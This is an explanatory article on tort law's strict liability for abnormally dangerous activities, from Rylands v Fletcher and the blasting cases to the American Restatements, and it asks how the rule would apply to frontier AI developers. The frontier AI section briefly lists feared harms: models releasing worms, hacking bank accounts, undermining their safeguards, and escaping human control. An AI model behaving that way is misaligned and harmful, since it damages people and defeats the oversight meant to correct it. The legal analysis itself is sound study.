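# Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities and the risk of AI catastrophe

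## Fault, strict liability and risks imposed without consent

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is a rule of the common law, the largely judge-made law of England, the United States and other countries whose legal systems descend from England's. It requires anyone who carries on certain very dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, to pay for the harm they cause, even if they took every reasonable care. The rule is an exception, because after most accidents an injured person can recover money only by showing that somebody was careless. The rule grew out of an English dispute over a reservoir that burst in 1860, and American courts and scholars reworked it over the following century. Lawyers and legislators now argue about whether it should cover the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

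The rule deals with imposed risk, which is a chance of harm that one party's conduct creates for others who have not consented to it. People mostly can't bargain over such risks, although in principle a firm that wants to blast could pay its neighbours to accept the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* points out that no driver could negotiate with everyone a car journey might injure, and no pedestrian could negotiate with every driver. The law therefore has to set terms that the parties never agreed to.

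### Suing for an injury

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person (the plaintiff) can sue whoever allegedly caused the injury (the defendant), usually for money. The state need not take part, and a defendant who loses does not go to prison. The plaintiff only has to show that each element of the claim is more probable than not, a much lower standard than the criminal one of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Most suits settle before trial.

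The most common claim after an accident is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), the plaintiff must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between the two is direct enough for a court to think it fair to hold the defendant responsible, which usually rules out remote or unforeseeable harm. Under strict liability, the plaintiff must still prove injury and causation, but the defendant can be liable even if they took reasonable care.

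A plaintiff who wins normally gets damages. Compensatory damages cover the loss, so a defendant who does $3,000 of damage to a house owes its owner $3,000. If the defendant behaved especially badly, a court may add punitive damages. The other main remedy is an injunction, an order to stop the harmful activity. An injunction can in principle prevent harm before it happens, but courts use it sparingly for this purpose. *Theories of Tort Law*, an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the injunction against future harm as an exception for harm that is "virtually certain". A one-in-a-hundred chance of wrecking the house next door falls far short of that standard.

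### The Hand formula

The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs close by had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the previous evening. With nobody aboard to notice the leak, it sank. The court had to decide whether the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended. If so, the owner would have to bear part of its own loss.

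Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability $P$ that the barge would break away, the size of the loss $L$ if she did, and the burden $B$ of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

$$B < P \times L$$

that is, when the precaution costs less than the loss it would prevent, discounted by the chance of that loss. In a crowded wartime harbour, with tugs constantly shifting barges about, the court thought it fair to expect someone on board during the working hours of daylight. The owner therefore bore a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand put no number on any of the three quantities, and in most real disputes nobody could do so with much confidence.

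Suppose a firm blasts rock near a house. It has taken all the ordinary precautions, but there is still a 1% chance that the blast will cause a $1 million loss. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains when everyone takes reasonable care. One further precaution would remove it, at a cost of $50,000. Because that is more than the expected loss of $10,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000), the firm may skip the precaution without being negligent. If the blast then wrecks the house, the neighbour bears the $1 million loss under a negligence rule, whereas the firm pays it under strict liability.

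In this example, the stricter rule doesn't make the blast safer, because a firm that expects to pay $10,000 on average for the accident will not spend $50,000 to avoid it. Over a hundred such jobs, the precaution would cost $5 million and prevent, on average, one accident costing $1 million. The firm therefore takes the same care under either rule, but the rule determines who bears the loss, and the firm may do less blasting if it has to pay.

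Economists of law disagree about whether that change is worth making. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Posner argued that when a precaution costs more than it saves, making the injurer pay only moves money from one person to another without improving safety. Guido Calabresi's work supports the opposite view, at least for businesses that regularly injure people, because a company that pays for all its accidents has a continuing reason to look for new, safer methods. In the blasting example, a firm facing strict liability would gain from inventing an equally effective $8,000 precaution. Under negligence, it has less reason to look for one because it can already leave the loss with the neighbour.

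The neighbour may not care much about either argument. The Hand formula weighs the firm's costs against the neighbour's losses as though one person bore both. Somebody who accepted a 1% chance of losing $1 million to save $50,000 would be making a sensible bet. Here the firm saves the $50,000, while the neighbour, who never agreed to the bet, bears the risk of losing $1 million.

### Permission, payment and wrong

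People often confuse three questions about dangerous activities. The first is whether a firm may take a risk such as blasting near a neighbour's house. The second is who pays if the blast causes harm. The third is whether the firm wrongs the neighbour just by exposing her to the risk, even if the blast does no harm.

Under negligence law, whether a blasting firm must pay for damage depends on whether it was entitled to blast as it did. If a court decides that the firm took reasonable care, the firm was entitled to do so and owes nothing. Strict liability separates the two questions, so the firm may blast but must pay for any damage the blast does. A regulator's licence permits the blasting but need not determine whether the firm must pay for the damage.

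Tort law usually doesn't let people sue over a risk that never harmed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reckless drivers, only one of whom hits somebody. Both have breached a duty to the people they endangered, but only the driver who caused harm is liable. Some plaintiffs have asked courts to treat exposure to danger as itself an injury, with mixed results.

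Philosophers have found the question harder than most courts have. Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of violating someone's rights would itself violate those rights. If any increase in the chance of killing a person counts, then driving a car in the town where she lives violates her rights, and ordinary life becomes impossible. Nozick did not find it credible that a tradition of rights that treats stealing even a pin as a violation could ignore risks below some threshold probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that this tradition sets no minimum size for certain harms, so it is hard to see why it should set a minimum probability for possible ones. According to work on rights against risk at Stockholm University, Judith Jarvis Thomson concluded that a threshold was needed anyway to keep ordinary life possible.

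Another option is to allow the risk and compensate whoever gets hurt. Nozick considered this too and was not fully satisfied with it. Strict liability does nearly the same thing, and this resemblance is much of the reason the legal rule interests philosophers.

### Limits stated as numbers

Safety regulators do use thresholds. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's national regulator for risks from work, treats a risk of death below one in a million per year as "broadly acceptable". The regulator would not usually demand further measures below that level unless they were reasonably practicable. Where an activity that benefits society at large puts outsiders in danger, the upper limit for any one of them is 1 in 10,000 per year. Above that, the risk is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Between the two figures, people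 may have to live with the risk provided its creator keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable. Under a separate limit for disasters, an accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year.

HSE describes these as guidelines to apply with common sense, and admits that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. Still, they cap the permissible risk, which the Hand formula cannot do. A 30% chance of killing someone could pass the formula if precautions were expensive enough. HSE raised the same objection to pure cost-benefit tests, adding that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely they are.

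The numeric limits do not settle who pays when someone is harmed. Suppose a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, which the regulator considers acceptable. On average, one of them dies every year, and meeting the limit does not compensate the family.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strict liability from negligence by the content of the duty. Under negligence, a motorist must not harm people by driving carelessly, while under strict liability, a blaster must not harm people by blasting, even if the blasting is done carefully. A blaster who injures someone has breached that duty, and owes the same for the same injury, whether the chance of harm was one in a billion or one in ten. Nobody has to decide in advance what probability is acceptable, or even know the probability. Some people therefore see strict liability as a model for handling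 imposed risk without a threshold.

That description is accurate about payment but otherwise misleading. Courts must first decide which activities are dangerous enough to fall under the rule. Under the American Restatements, the degree of risk is one factor in that decision, so there is a rough threshold. The rule also sets no upper limit on risk, so a wealthy firm could run a 50% chance of destroying the house next door as long as it was ready to pay for the house.

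### Frontier AI and three sizes of harm

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The feared catastrophes start with fairly ordinary failures. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a model that writes a computer worm during testing, which then escapes to millions of machines, a model that hacks into bank accounts because a user told it to make money, and a criminal who uses a poorly safeguarded model to build a destructive worm. Developers' safety policies also cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI systems that improve themselves or undermine their safeguards. The worst fear, which the heads of several leading laboratories have voiced, is that people lose control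 of a system more capable than they are and humanity does not survive.

There is no agreed numerical limit on these risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast this with American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds describe what a model could help bring about, but not how likely the harm is or what likelihood would be unacceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, and urged the company to state the most risk it would accept, ideally as a probability and a severity. Because there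 is so little agreement on the probabilities, a rule that works without them is appealing.

But strict liability works through payment, so how well it works depends heavily on the size of the harm. Developers can pay for some AI harms. If a worm does $50 million of damage and its developer is worth billions, the developer can compensate the victims, and knowing it would have to gives it a reason to be careful.

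Other harms would exceed the defendant's assets. Suppose the blasting firm now has a 1% chance of breaking a dam and causing a $1 billion loss, but owns only $2 million. The expected loss is $10 million, so a $50,000 precaution is plainly worth taking. But the firm can lose at most $2 million, and 1% of that is $20,000, so on average it saves money by skipping the precaution. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the damages a court would award and so isn't deterred by the part nobody can collect. Van der Merwe and colleagues see the same limit for AI companies, since tort law gives a company no financial incentive to take proper care against harms so large that the damages would exceed its capitalization. The limit depends on the defendant. A very rich developer could pay for a disaster that would bankrupt a blasting firm many times over, but the damages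 from a pandemic that began with a model's help could exceed any company's assets.

A terminal harm, most clearly human extinction, leaves no one to compensate or no court to order compensation. More money or compulsory insurance might make it possible to compensate the victims of a billion-dollar flood, but neither would help after extinction, because no plaintiff would survive to sue. Of tort law's two main remedies, damages and injunctions, only an injunction could come in time, and the plaintiff would have to seek it while the catastrophe was still only a risk.

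## The burst reservoir: Rylands v Fletcher

In 1860 John Rylands, a Lancashire textile manufacturer, and Jehu Horrocks needed more water for the steam-powered mill they owned together, so they hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir nearby. While digging the bed, the workmen found five old vertical shafts, filled with soil like the ground around them. According to the report of the case in the Court of Exchequer, *Rylands and Another v Fletcher* (1865), neither the mill owners nor the people they employed suspected that the shafts led down to disused coal workings. The contractors took too little care to ensure that the ground there could bear the weight of the water.

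Thomas Fletcher leased coal mines nearby, and his miners had already dug into the same old workings. On the morning of 11 December 1860, when the new reservoir was only partly full, one of the shafts gave way. The water dropped into the old passages and flooded Fletcher's mine, causing £937 of damage. He eventually abandoned his mines, as Shugerman recounts in *The Floodgates of Strict Liability* (2000).

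Fletcher sued for negligence, but the contractors had been careless and the mill owners had not. Shugerman explains that the law at that time did not hold an employer responsible for an independent contractor's carelessness. Trespass and nuisance did not fit the facts well either. Trespass covered direct invasions of land, and this water had flowed in indirectly, underground. Nuisance, the claim for interfering with a neighbour's use of land, normally dealt with continuing problems such as smoke or a bad smell, whereas the reservoir had burst once.

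Two of the three judges in the Court of Exchequer therefore found for the mill owners. The third, Baron Bramwell, dissented because he thought the owners were liable simply for causing water to flow into the mine that would not otherwise have gone there.

### "Likely to do mischief if it escapes"

Fletcher appealed to the Court of Exchequer Chamber, where six judges unanimously decided in his favour in 1866. Mr Justice Blackburn wrote their judgment. Under his rule, a person who gathers on his land, for his own purposes, "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for all the damage that naturally follows from its escape. Blackburn compared Fletcher to a farmer whose neighbour's cattle eat his corn, and to a householder whose cellar fills with filth from the privy next door. Both are blameless and would have lost nothing if the neighbour had not brought the cattle or the filth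 onto his own property.

The word "likely" in this rule applies to what happens after an escape. Blackburn did not require the escape itself to be likely. A neighbour's overall chance of suffering harm is the product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{escape}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{escape})$$

Blackburn's condition concerns only the last term, the chance of harm if the thing does get out. A reservoir above a coal mine meets the condition even if such reservoirs burst only once in ten thousand years. Lord Bingham spelled this out in the House of Lords' *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003). He required the defendant to have done something that he recognised, or should have recognised, as exceptionally dangerous if there were an escape, "however unlikely an escape may have been thought to be".

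Suppose a reservoir has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of bursting and doing £10 million of damage, while a household pipe has a 1 in 10 chance of leaking and doing £10,000 of damage. The expected loss is £1,000 a year in both cases, so the Hand formula would justify spending the same amount to prevent either. Bingham's test would cover the reservoir but probably not the pipe. A court applying the test doesn't have to estimate the chance of a burst, but it does have to decide whether the danger would be great enough if the water escaped.

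Blackburn also wrote that the owner knows the thing will do mischief if it reaches his neighbour's land. Rylands knew that water floods mines, but he did not know that there was a route from his reservoir to Fletcher's mine. When the mill owners appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, their barristers made this their main point. According to the law report, *John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks Plaintiffs in Error; and Thomas Fletcher*, they argued that nobody should have to pay for damage if they did not know of its possible cause and could not have prevented it by taking care.

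The House of Lords rejected the argument in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). Lord Cairns called the principles "extremely simple" and adopted Blackburn's rule. Lord Cranworth added that the owner of a dangerous thing that escapes is responsible "however careful he may have been". Both judges thought it enough that the mill owners had brought the water there and that it had done the damage.

Blackburn later insisted that this had been the law for at least 300 years. Lord Hoffmann, another of the judges in *Transco*, disagreed. The older cases mostly concerned people who knew that their water or fumes were reaching the neighbours, if only because the neighbours had complained, and the courts had to decide whether the neighbours must put up with it. Hoffmann regarded *Rylands* as the first clear case of liability for an escape where the plaintiff did not claim that anyone had intended it or could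 reasonably have foreseen it.

None of the judges who found for Fletcher suggested that Rylands should not have built the reservoir. Lord Hobhouse observed in *Transco* that the law can either restrict a dangerous use of land or allow it and make the owner pay for the consequences, and that Blackburn had chosen the second. Hobhouse thought this was fair because the owner creates and controls the risk, while the neighbours have no control over it. But the rule gave Fletcher no claim for damages on 10 December 1860, the day before the reservoir burst, although the water was already pressing on the old shafts.

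### Natural and non-natural use

Lord Cairns added one distinction, between "natural" and "non-natural" uses of land, and held that an owner acted at his own peril only when the use was non-natural. He and Lord Cranworth illustrated the difference with two earlier mining cases. In *Smith v Kenrick* (1849), a mine owner dug out all his coal and left no barrier, so water seeped down into the mine below. He was not liable, because the water had followed its natural course and the lower mine's owner could have kept a barrier of his own. In *Baird v Williamson* (1863), the owner of the upper mine pumped up extra water to work his own coal, and it ran into the neighbouring mine. He was liable, although he had not been negligent.

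Cairns seems to have distinguished natural from non-natural uses of land by who put the water there. The test changed in *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), where somebody had deliberately blocked a washbasin on the top floor of a building and left the tap running, which ruined the stock of a business below. Lord Moulton decided that strict liability required "some special use bringing with it increased danger to others". He excluded ordinary uses of land and any use "proper for the general benefit of the community". From then on, a non-natural use meant roughly an unusual one.

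This change meant that a dangerous activity could fall outside the rule just by becoming common. In *Transco*, Lord Walker gave the example of the internal combustion engine, which people first regarded as a dangerous innovation and now regard as a basic necessity. A common activity may injure someone just as badly as a rare one. The best defence of treating the two differently is that the victim of a common activity probably imposes the same risk on others.

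The exclusion for activities of general benefit is harder to defend, and both Bingham and Walker refused to rely on it. Walker thought judges could not sensibly weigh the general good against one person's risk. Any useful factory might qualify for the exclusion, and its neighbours would then pay for its accidents while everyone else benefited.

### Excuses for an escape

Blackburn said an owner could excuse himself if the escape was the neighbour's own fault, and perhaps if it was an act of God, meaning an overwhelming natural event. Judges soon added other excuses. Each one shifts some of the risk back to the neighbour.

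In *Nichols v Marsland* (1876), the Court of Appeal held that a woman was not liable when her dam broke in an exceptional flood. People living below a dam therefore bear the risk of the worst storms. In *Rickards v Lothian*, a stranger's act also excused the defendant, which left the shopkeeper to pursue a vandal who might be unknown or penniless.

Hoffmann complained in *Transco* that nobody who seriously wanted businesses to bear the risks they create would allow either excuse, because storms and vandals are among the most common reasons water escapes. Hobhouse replied that these were questions of causation, and that an owner does not cause a disaster that reasonable foresight could not have guarded against. This fits badly with Blackburn's reason for holding the owner liable, which was that there would have been no mischief if he had not brought the thing onto his land. That is just as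 true when a storm or a vandal lets it out.

Consent is a different kind of excuse, because a risk the neighbour has accepted is no longer imposed. In *Carstairs v Taylor* (1871), a rat gnawed through a wooden gutter box on a warehouse roof, and rainwater soaked the part of the building the plaintiff rented. The gutter served the whole building, so the plaintiff also benefited from it. Hobhouse read the case as one of implied consent and connected it with a wider principle of "give and take, live and let live" between neighbours. The American scholar George Fletcher based his reading of *Rylands* on a similar idea of reciprocity.

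The last excuse is statutory authority. If Parliament has authorised the dangerous works and the operator runs them without negligence, an injured neighbour gets nothing unless the statute provides for payment. Blackburn himself advised the House of Lords to this effect in an 1869 railway case. Bramwell disagreed because he thought the public, not the neighbours, should pay for works that benefit the public. Lord Scott defended the excuse in *Transco* by saying that people are expected to tolerate the side effects of an activity Parliament has approved, as long as the operator takes due care. Parliament's permission thus replaces the neighbour's consent. India's Supreme Court has refused to allow hazardous industries excuses of this kind.

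### The dam disasters

The legal historian A. W. B. Simpson argued in 1984 that English judges adopted strict liability in the middle of the nineteenth century, when negligence was becoming the general rule, because they were thinking about dams. Two reservoirs had failed catastrophically, one in 1852 and the other on 12 March 1864, when the Bradfield Reservoir near Sheffield burst and killed about 250 people. The second failure came between the first hearing of Fletcher's claim and the appeals.

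Bingham found this convincing in *Transco*, and there is some direct evidence for it. Blackburn mentioned burst reservoirs in his judgment, and Cairns, as a barrister, had advised on compensation after the 1864 disaster. Rylands's reservoir was also large. Simpson visited it and found it still in use, covering an acre and a half and holding more than 4 million gallons. Shugerman traces a similar reaction in the United States, where many state courts adopted the rule after the Johnstown Flood of 1889.

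The disasters explain the timing of the rule better than its scope. Blackburn's judgment covered cattle and "stenches" as well as water. Hoffmann attributed this breadth to the way common-law judges work from general principles, which meant they could not simply announce a rule for reservoirs. But the rule would not have helped the victims at Bradfield, because that reservoir was built under statutory powers, and people whose land it flooded would have had no remedy without proof of negligence.

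Simpson also wrote that people living below a large dam may feel permanently threatened, and powerless to do anything about it, whether or not dams often fail. He thought nuclear power stations had the same effect in his own day. Walker quoted the passage in *Transco* to explain what makes a use of land specially dangerous. The sense of threat can therefore help to bring an activity under the rule, but people cannot recover damages under the rule just for living with that threat.

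### Later cases in England and Australia

In August 1942 a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured a Mrs Read, whom the wartime government had directed to work there as an inspector. She did not allege negligence. In *Read v J Lyons & Co* (1947), her lawyers asked the House of Lords to turn *Rylands* into a general principle that whoever creates an unusual danger must pay for the harm it does. The judges refused. They treated the rule as part of the law between occupiers of land, and held that it required an escape from a place the defendant controlled to a place outside it. Mrs Read could not recover for her injuries because she had been inside the factory, though by the same reasoning someone living across the road might have recovered for a broken window.

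The next restriction limited liability to foreseeable types of harm. Eastern Counties Leather used the solvent perchloroethene to degrease pelts at its tannery, and small spills over the years seeped into the ground and reached a water company's borehole about 1.3 miles away. In *Cambridge Water Company v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993), the trial judge rejected the *Rylands* claim because he thought using the solvent was a natural use of a tannery's land. The House of Lords disagreed, and Lord Goff called the storage of such chemicals an almost classic non-natural use. The water company still lost because Goff held that the defendant must have been able to foresee the relevant type of harm, and nobody could have foreseen damage to a water supply when the spills happened.

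Goff reasoned that *Rylands* had grown out of nuisance, where a defendant is liable only for foreseeable kinds of damage. The defendant can still be liable if the escape itself was unforeseeable. The foreseeability requirement leaves a serious gap for new technologies, because neighbours bear the loss from any kind of danger that science has not yet recognised. Goff also said that Parliament was, in general, better placed than the courts to impose strict liability for high-risk operations, since a statute can name the activities it covers.

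Three months later, in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Property Ltd* (1994), the High Court of Australia went further. Fire had destroyed a large quantity of vegetables that General Jones, a food company, was storing in a building owned by the port authority at Burnie in Tasmania. A majority held that ordinary negligence had absorbed the *Rylands* rule. They found its key terms, "dangerous" and "non-natural", too obscure to apply consistently. They also thought that earlier decisions had already weakened the rule, that negligence law had expanded enormously since the 1860s, and that most plaintiffs who could win under *Rylands* would win in negligence anyway. The port authority still had to pay. *The Demise of the Rule in Rylands v Fletcher?* (1995) read the English and Australian decisions together as suggesting that there was no longer good reason to keep the rule as a separate tort.

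The Australian approach is less of a retreat from strict liability than it sounds. The majority held that someone who brings a dangerous substance onto land, or lets others do so, cannot pass the duty of care to a contractor, and that the care required rises with the danger. Fletcher might well have won on that basis, since Rylands's contractors had been careless. But the approach removes liability for residual risk, so if everyone involved has been careful enough and the reservoir bursts anyway, the neighbour bears the loss.

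In *Transco*, the House of Lords had its own chance to abolish the rule. A water pipe supplying 66 council flats had leaked for some time before anyone found and repaired the leak, and the water had soaked the ground nearby. Four days after the discovery, an embankment collapsed and left 27 metres of high-pressure gas main unsupported. The gas company spent £93,681 making the main safe before it could crack, then sued the council for the cost of preventing an accident. Hoffmann was willing to assume that such a cost was recoverable if the damage itself would have been. On that assumption, a plaintiff could recover before the worst had happened, but only after the escape had begun.

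The company lost, mainly because ordinary plumbing is neither exceptionally dangerous nor unusual. But the judges kept the rule. Bingham thought there was still a small category of cases in which liability without fault was just, and pointed out that Parliament had passed laws on the assumption that the rule existed. Walker worried about the difficulty of proving negligence against a powerful company, whereas under *Rylands* such a company has to prove its excuse.

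The Law Lords kept rather little of the rule. Bingham and Hoffmann both said that it protects only interests in land and gives no damages for death or personal injury. On that view, if a reservoir bursts without negligence and drowns a family, the rule covers the damage to the house but not the deaths. Hoffmann noted that counsel had found no reported case since the Second World War in which anyone had won under the rule, and concluded that all the intellectual effort devoted to it had "brought forth a mouse". He also proposed asking whether the plaintiff could reasonably have insured against the damage. Hobhouse objected that insurance costs money, and that the person who creates a risk should bear the cost of insuring against it.

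English courts have continued in the same direction. *Stannard v Gore* (2012) concerned a fire that spread from a tyre business to the property next door, and the Court of Appeal denied strict liability because the fire had escaped but the tyres had not. *Insurance between neighbours* treats the case as part of a long decline in which technical requirements have taken priority over any underlying principle.

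Parliament has imposed stricter liability in particular industries. Under the Water Industry Act 1991, a water company must pay for damage from a burst main "however caused", so it cannot blame a storm or a vandal. But the act excludes some victims, including gas suppliers. In *Transco*, Hoffmann thought the water authority's high-pressure main a much more plausible source of danger than the council's three-inch pipe, which had leaked. If the main had leaked instead, the gas company would have had no claim under the act, and the authority's statutory powers would have ruled out *Rylands* as well.

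## Blasting cases and the three American Restatements

American courts were slow to accept *Rylands*. Two states followed it almost at once, but New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey rejected it in the 1870s, and several more had done so by the early 1900s. Gerald Boston's *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999) repeats an explanation from William Prosser, a leading American scholar of torts, who thought the judges had misread the English decision as making people liable whenever anything under their control escaped and did harm. The judges were also worried about industry.

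In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and landed on Harvey Losee's premises. A jury found the Saratoga Paper Company negligent but not two other defendants, and Losee argued that those two should be liable anyway. Robert Earl, who wrote the opinion, disagreed. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads", he wrote. He reasoned that anyone they injure by unavoidable accident has already been compensated, partly by his share of the general good and partly by his freedom to put the same things on his own land.

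This argument is strongest when people actually expose each other to similar risks. A householder who never wants a boiler gains very little from the freedom to own one, and the neighbours whom the boiler missed had the same share of the general good as Losee without suffering his damage.

In *Brown v. Collins* (1873), decided by the New Hampshire Supreme Court, a careful driver's horses took fright, bolted and broke a post on the plaintiff's land. Judge Charles Doe thought the reasoning in *Rylands* would make people liable for every accident of this sort. A man who lit his hearth with the utmost care would face ruin if a spark from his chimney burned down the neighbourhood, and Doe did not believe that the law could put "so serious an obstacle in the way of progress". Blackburn had treated road accidents differently, reasoning that people beside a highway accept its unavoidable dangers.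 Doe objected that all of London is near a street, so if living somewhere counts as consent, hardly any risk is imposed.

Doe also considered a narrower rule. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the future Supreme Court justice, had suggested that English judges were really making people in "extra-hazardous" occupations carry their own risks. Doe doubted that danger could work as a legal test. He predicted, largely correctly, that either juries would argue over the degree of danger in every case or judges would devise tests of peril that shifted with time and place.

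### Stones and shock waves

New York already made blasters pay for some harm without fault. In *Hay v. the Cohoes Company* (1849), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, a company blasting a canal with gunpowder sent stones flying into the front stoop of Hay's house and knocked it down. Judge Gardiner held the company liable without proof of carelessness. He reasoned that the company had a right to dig, but Hay had a stronger right to the undisturbed possession of his property. Gardiner added that if the company could demolish the stoop this way without liability, it could demolish the whole house.

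He reasoned that the company's wrong was throwing stones onto another man's land, which would have been just as bad if done by hand. The danger of gunpowder did not matter to this reasoning. Earl could therefore leave *Hay* standing in 1873. He thought the canal company had thrown the rocks as surely as if its workmen had picked them up, whereas nobody had thrown the boiler.

But blasting can also wreck a building by shaking the air and the ground, even if no stone hits it. In *Booth v. Rome, Watertown & Ogdensburg Terminal Railroad Company* (1893), the New York court required proof of negligence for this kind of damage, though not for damage from thrown stones. In *Newell v. Woolfolk* (1895), another New York case, vibrations from blasting for a railroad cutting near Mount Vernon had cracked the walls and ceilings of a house about 200 feet away. Under *Booth*, the owner could not recover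 just by proving the damage.

The Second Circuit attacked this distinction in *Exner v. Sherman Power Const. Co.* (1931). A company working on a hydroelectric project at Bellows Falls, Vermont, kept dynamite in a small hut by the river. In February 1928 the hut blew up and killed three workmen. The explosion threw Delia Exner out of bed in her house 935 feet away and badly damaged the building, where she and her husband also ran a restaurant. A Vermont statute restricted the storage of dynamite within fifty rods (825 feet) of other people's inhabited buildings, so she lived too far away to rely on it. Nobody had proved negligence, and the deputy fire marshal had approved the hut.

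Judge Augustus Hand, a cousin of Learned Hand, held the company liable anyway. He saw no practical difference between a blast that throws rocks at people and one that knocks them down by shock, and thought the distinction survived only because of the old forms of lawsuit. He admitted that stored dynamite is less likely to do damage than dynamite in use, but quoted Holmes's view that the possibility of a great danger has the same effect as the probability of a smaller one. The Hand formula makes the same trade-off between probability and severity, but uses it to decide whether someone was careless. Augustus Hand was deciding whether a company should pay even if it had been careful.

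His court had earlier excused a railroad when a freight car full of dynamite exploded. He distinguished that case mainly because a railroad had to accept such freight, while the power company had chosen to store explosives for its own business.

New York's state courts followed *Booth* for much longer. In *Schlansky v. Augustus V. Riegel, Inc* (1961), plaintiffs asked the state's highest court to reconsider the rule, but it only softened the rule by allowing negligence to be inferred from extensive damage. A blaster who could show reasonable care was still not liable for vibration damage.

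The New York Court of Appeals changed that in *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969). Contractors building a tunnel for New York City had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. At trial she won about $4,400 and the owner of a car in the garage won $329, though neither tried to prove negligence. They lost on appeal because of *Booth*. The judges in *Booth* had feared that liability would keep owners from blasting and hold back "the building up of towns and cities". Chief Judge Fuld replied that the plaintiff in *Booth* had sought only compensation, not an end to the blasting, so the question was "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage". Fuld overruled *Booth* because he saw no reason to let a blaster impose a substantial risk on the neighbours without taking responsibility for it.

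Fuld's answer also weakens Earl's argument from progress. Making the owner pay for accidents closes a factory only if it earns too little to cover the damage it does. The plaintiffs had not yet won, though, because the contractors' expert blamed the damage on poor maintenance. The case went back to a lower court to weigh the evidence about the cause.

Maine required proof of negligence in blasting cases until *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), which Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)* reprints. Maine Drilling & Blasting set off more than 100 blasts for a new bridge and its access roads, the nearest about 100 feet from the Dyer family's home. Vera Dyer felt the whole house shake. By the following spring, the middle of the basement floor had dropped as much as three inches and the beam above it was sagging. Six blasts had slightly exceeded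 federal vibration guidelines, but the family's expert said that even blasting within the guidelines could damage a house built on fill of unknown quality.

The majority counted at least 41 states with some form of strict liability for blasting, only two of which clearly limited it to debris. New Hampshire, where Doe had rejected *Rylands*, still required negligence. Maine joined the 41, reasoning that careful blasting can still do damage and that whoever benefits from it should bear the cost. Two of the seven judges dissented on this point. Justice Alexander argued that the Dyers could go to trial on their negligence claim anyway. Chief Justice Saufley objected that the court was changing a settled business arrangement without any evidence about the effect on insurance costs or jobs. The majority expected costs to rise little, because state rules already required blasters to carry $500,000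 of liability insurance.

The Dyers still had to prove that the blasting had caused the damage. Because Maine had adopted a test from the Second Restatement, they also had to persuade the trial court that this particular blasting was abnormally dangerous. Most states don't require that second showing and hold a blaster liable for whatever damage the blasting causes.

### Three versions of the test

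A Restatement is a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often find it persuasive, but it binds them only if they adopt it. The Institute has published three different tests for strict liability.

Francis Bohlen drafted the 1938 test, which used the word "ultrahazardous". An activity qualified if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that "the utmost care" could not eliminate, and if it was not a matter of common usage. The definition did not require an escape from the defendant's land, so Mrs Read, who lost in England because she was inside the munitions factory when the shell exploded, could at least have argued her case under it.

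Prosser was in charge of drafting the Second Restatement, whose test appeared in final form in 1977. Section 520 replaced the definition with six factors for a court to consider:

- (a) a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or goods;
- (b) the likelihood that any harm will be great;
- (c) the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
- (d) the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
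- (e) the inappropriateness of the activity to the place;
- (f) the extent to which the activity's dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Formally, no single factor is required. Boston read roughly 100 decisions from a thirty-five-year period and found that plaintiffs rarely won, and that factor (c) was nearly always the reason they lost. Judges mostly asked whether care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, although the word in the text is "eliminate". They also tended to describe the activity broadly. If the activity is "storing petroleum underground", a sound tank makes it reasonably safe, but if it is storing petroleum in a tank that is already leaking, no amount of care will prevent harm. Boston concluded that courts had nearly abolished the rule because they trusted negligence law to control the danger.

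The Third Restatement (2010) went back to a definition. Under section 20, as set out in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and only if it is not an activity of common usage.

| | First (1938) | Second (1977) | Third (2010) |
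|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the category | Ultrahazardous | Abnormally dangerous | Abnormally dangerous |
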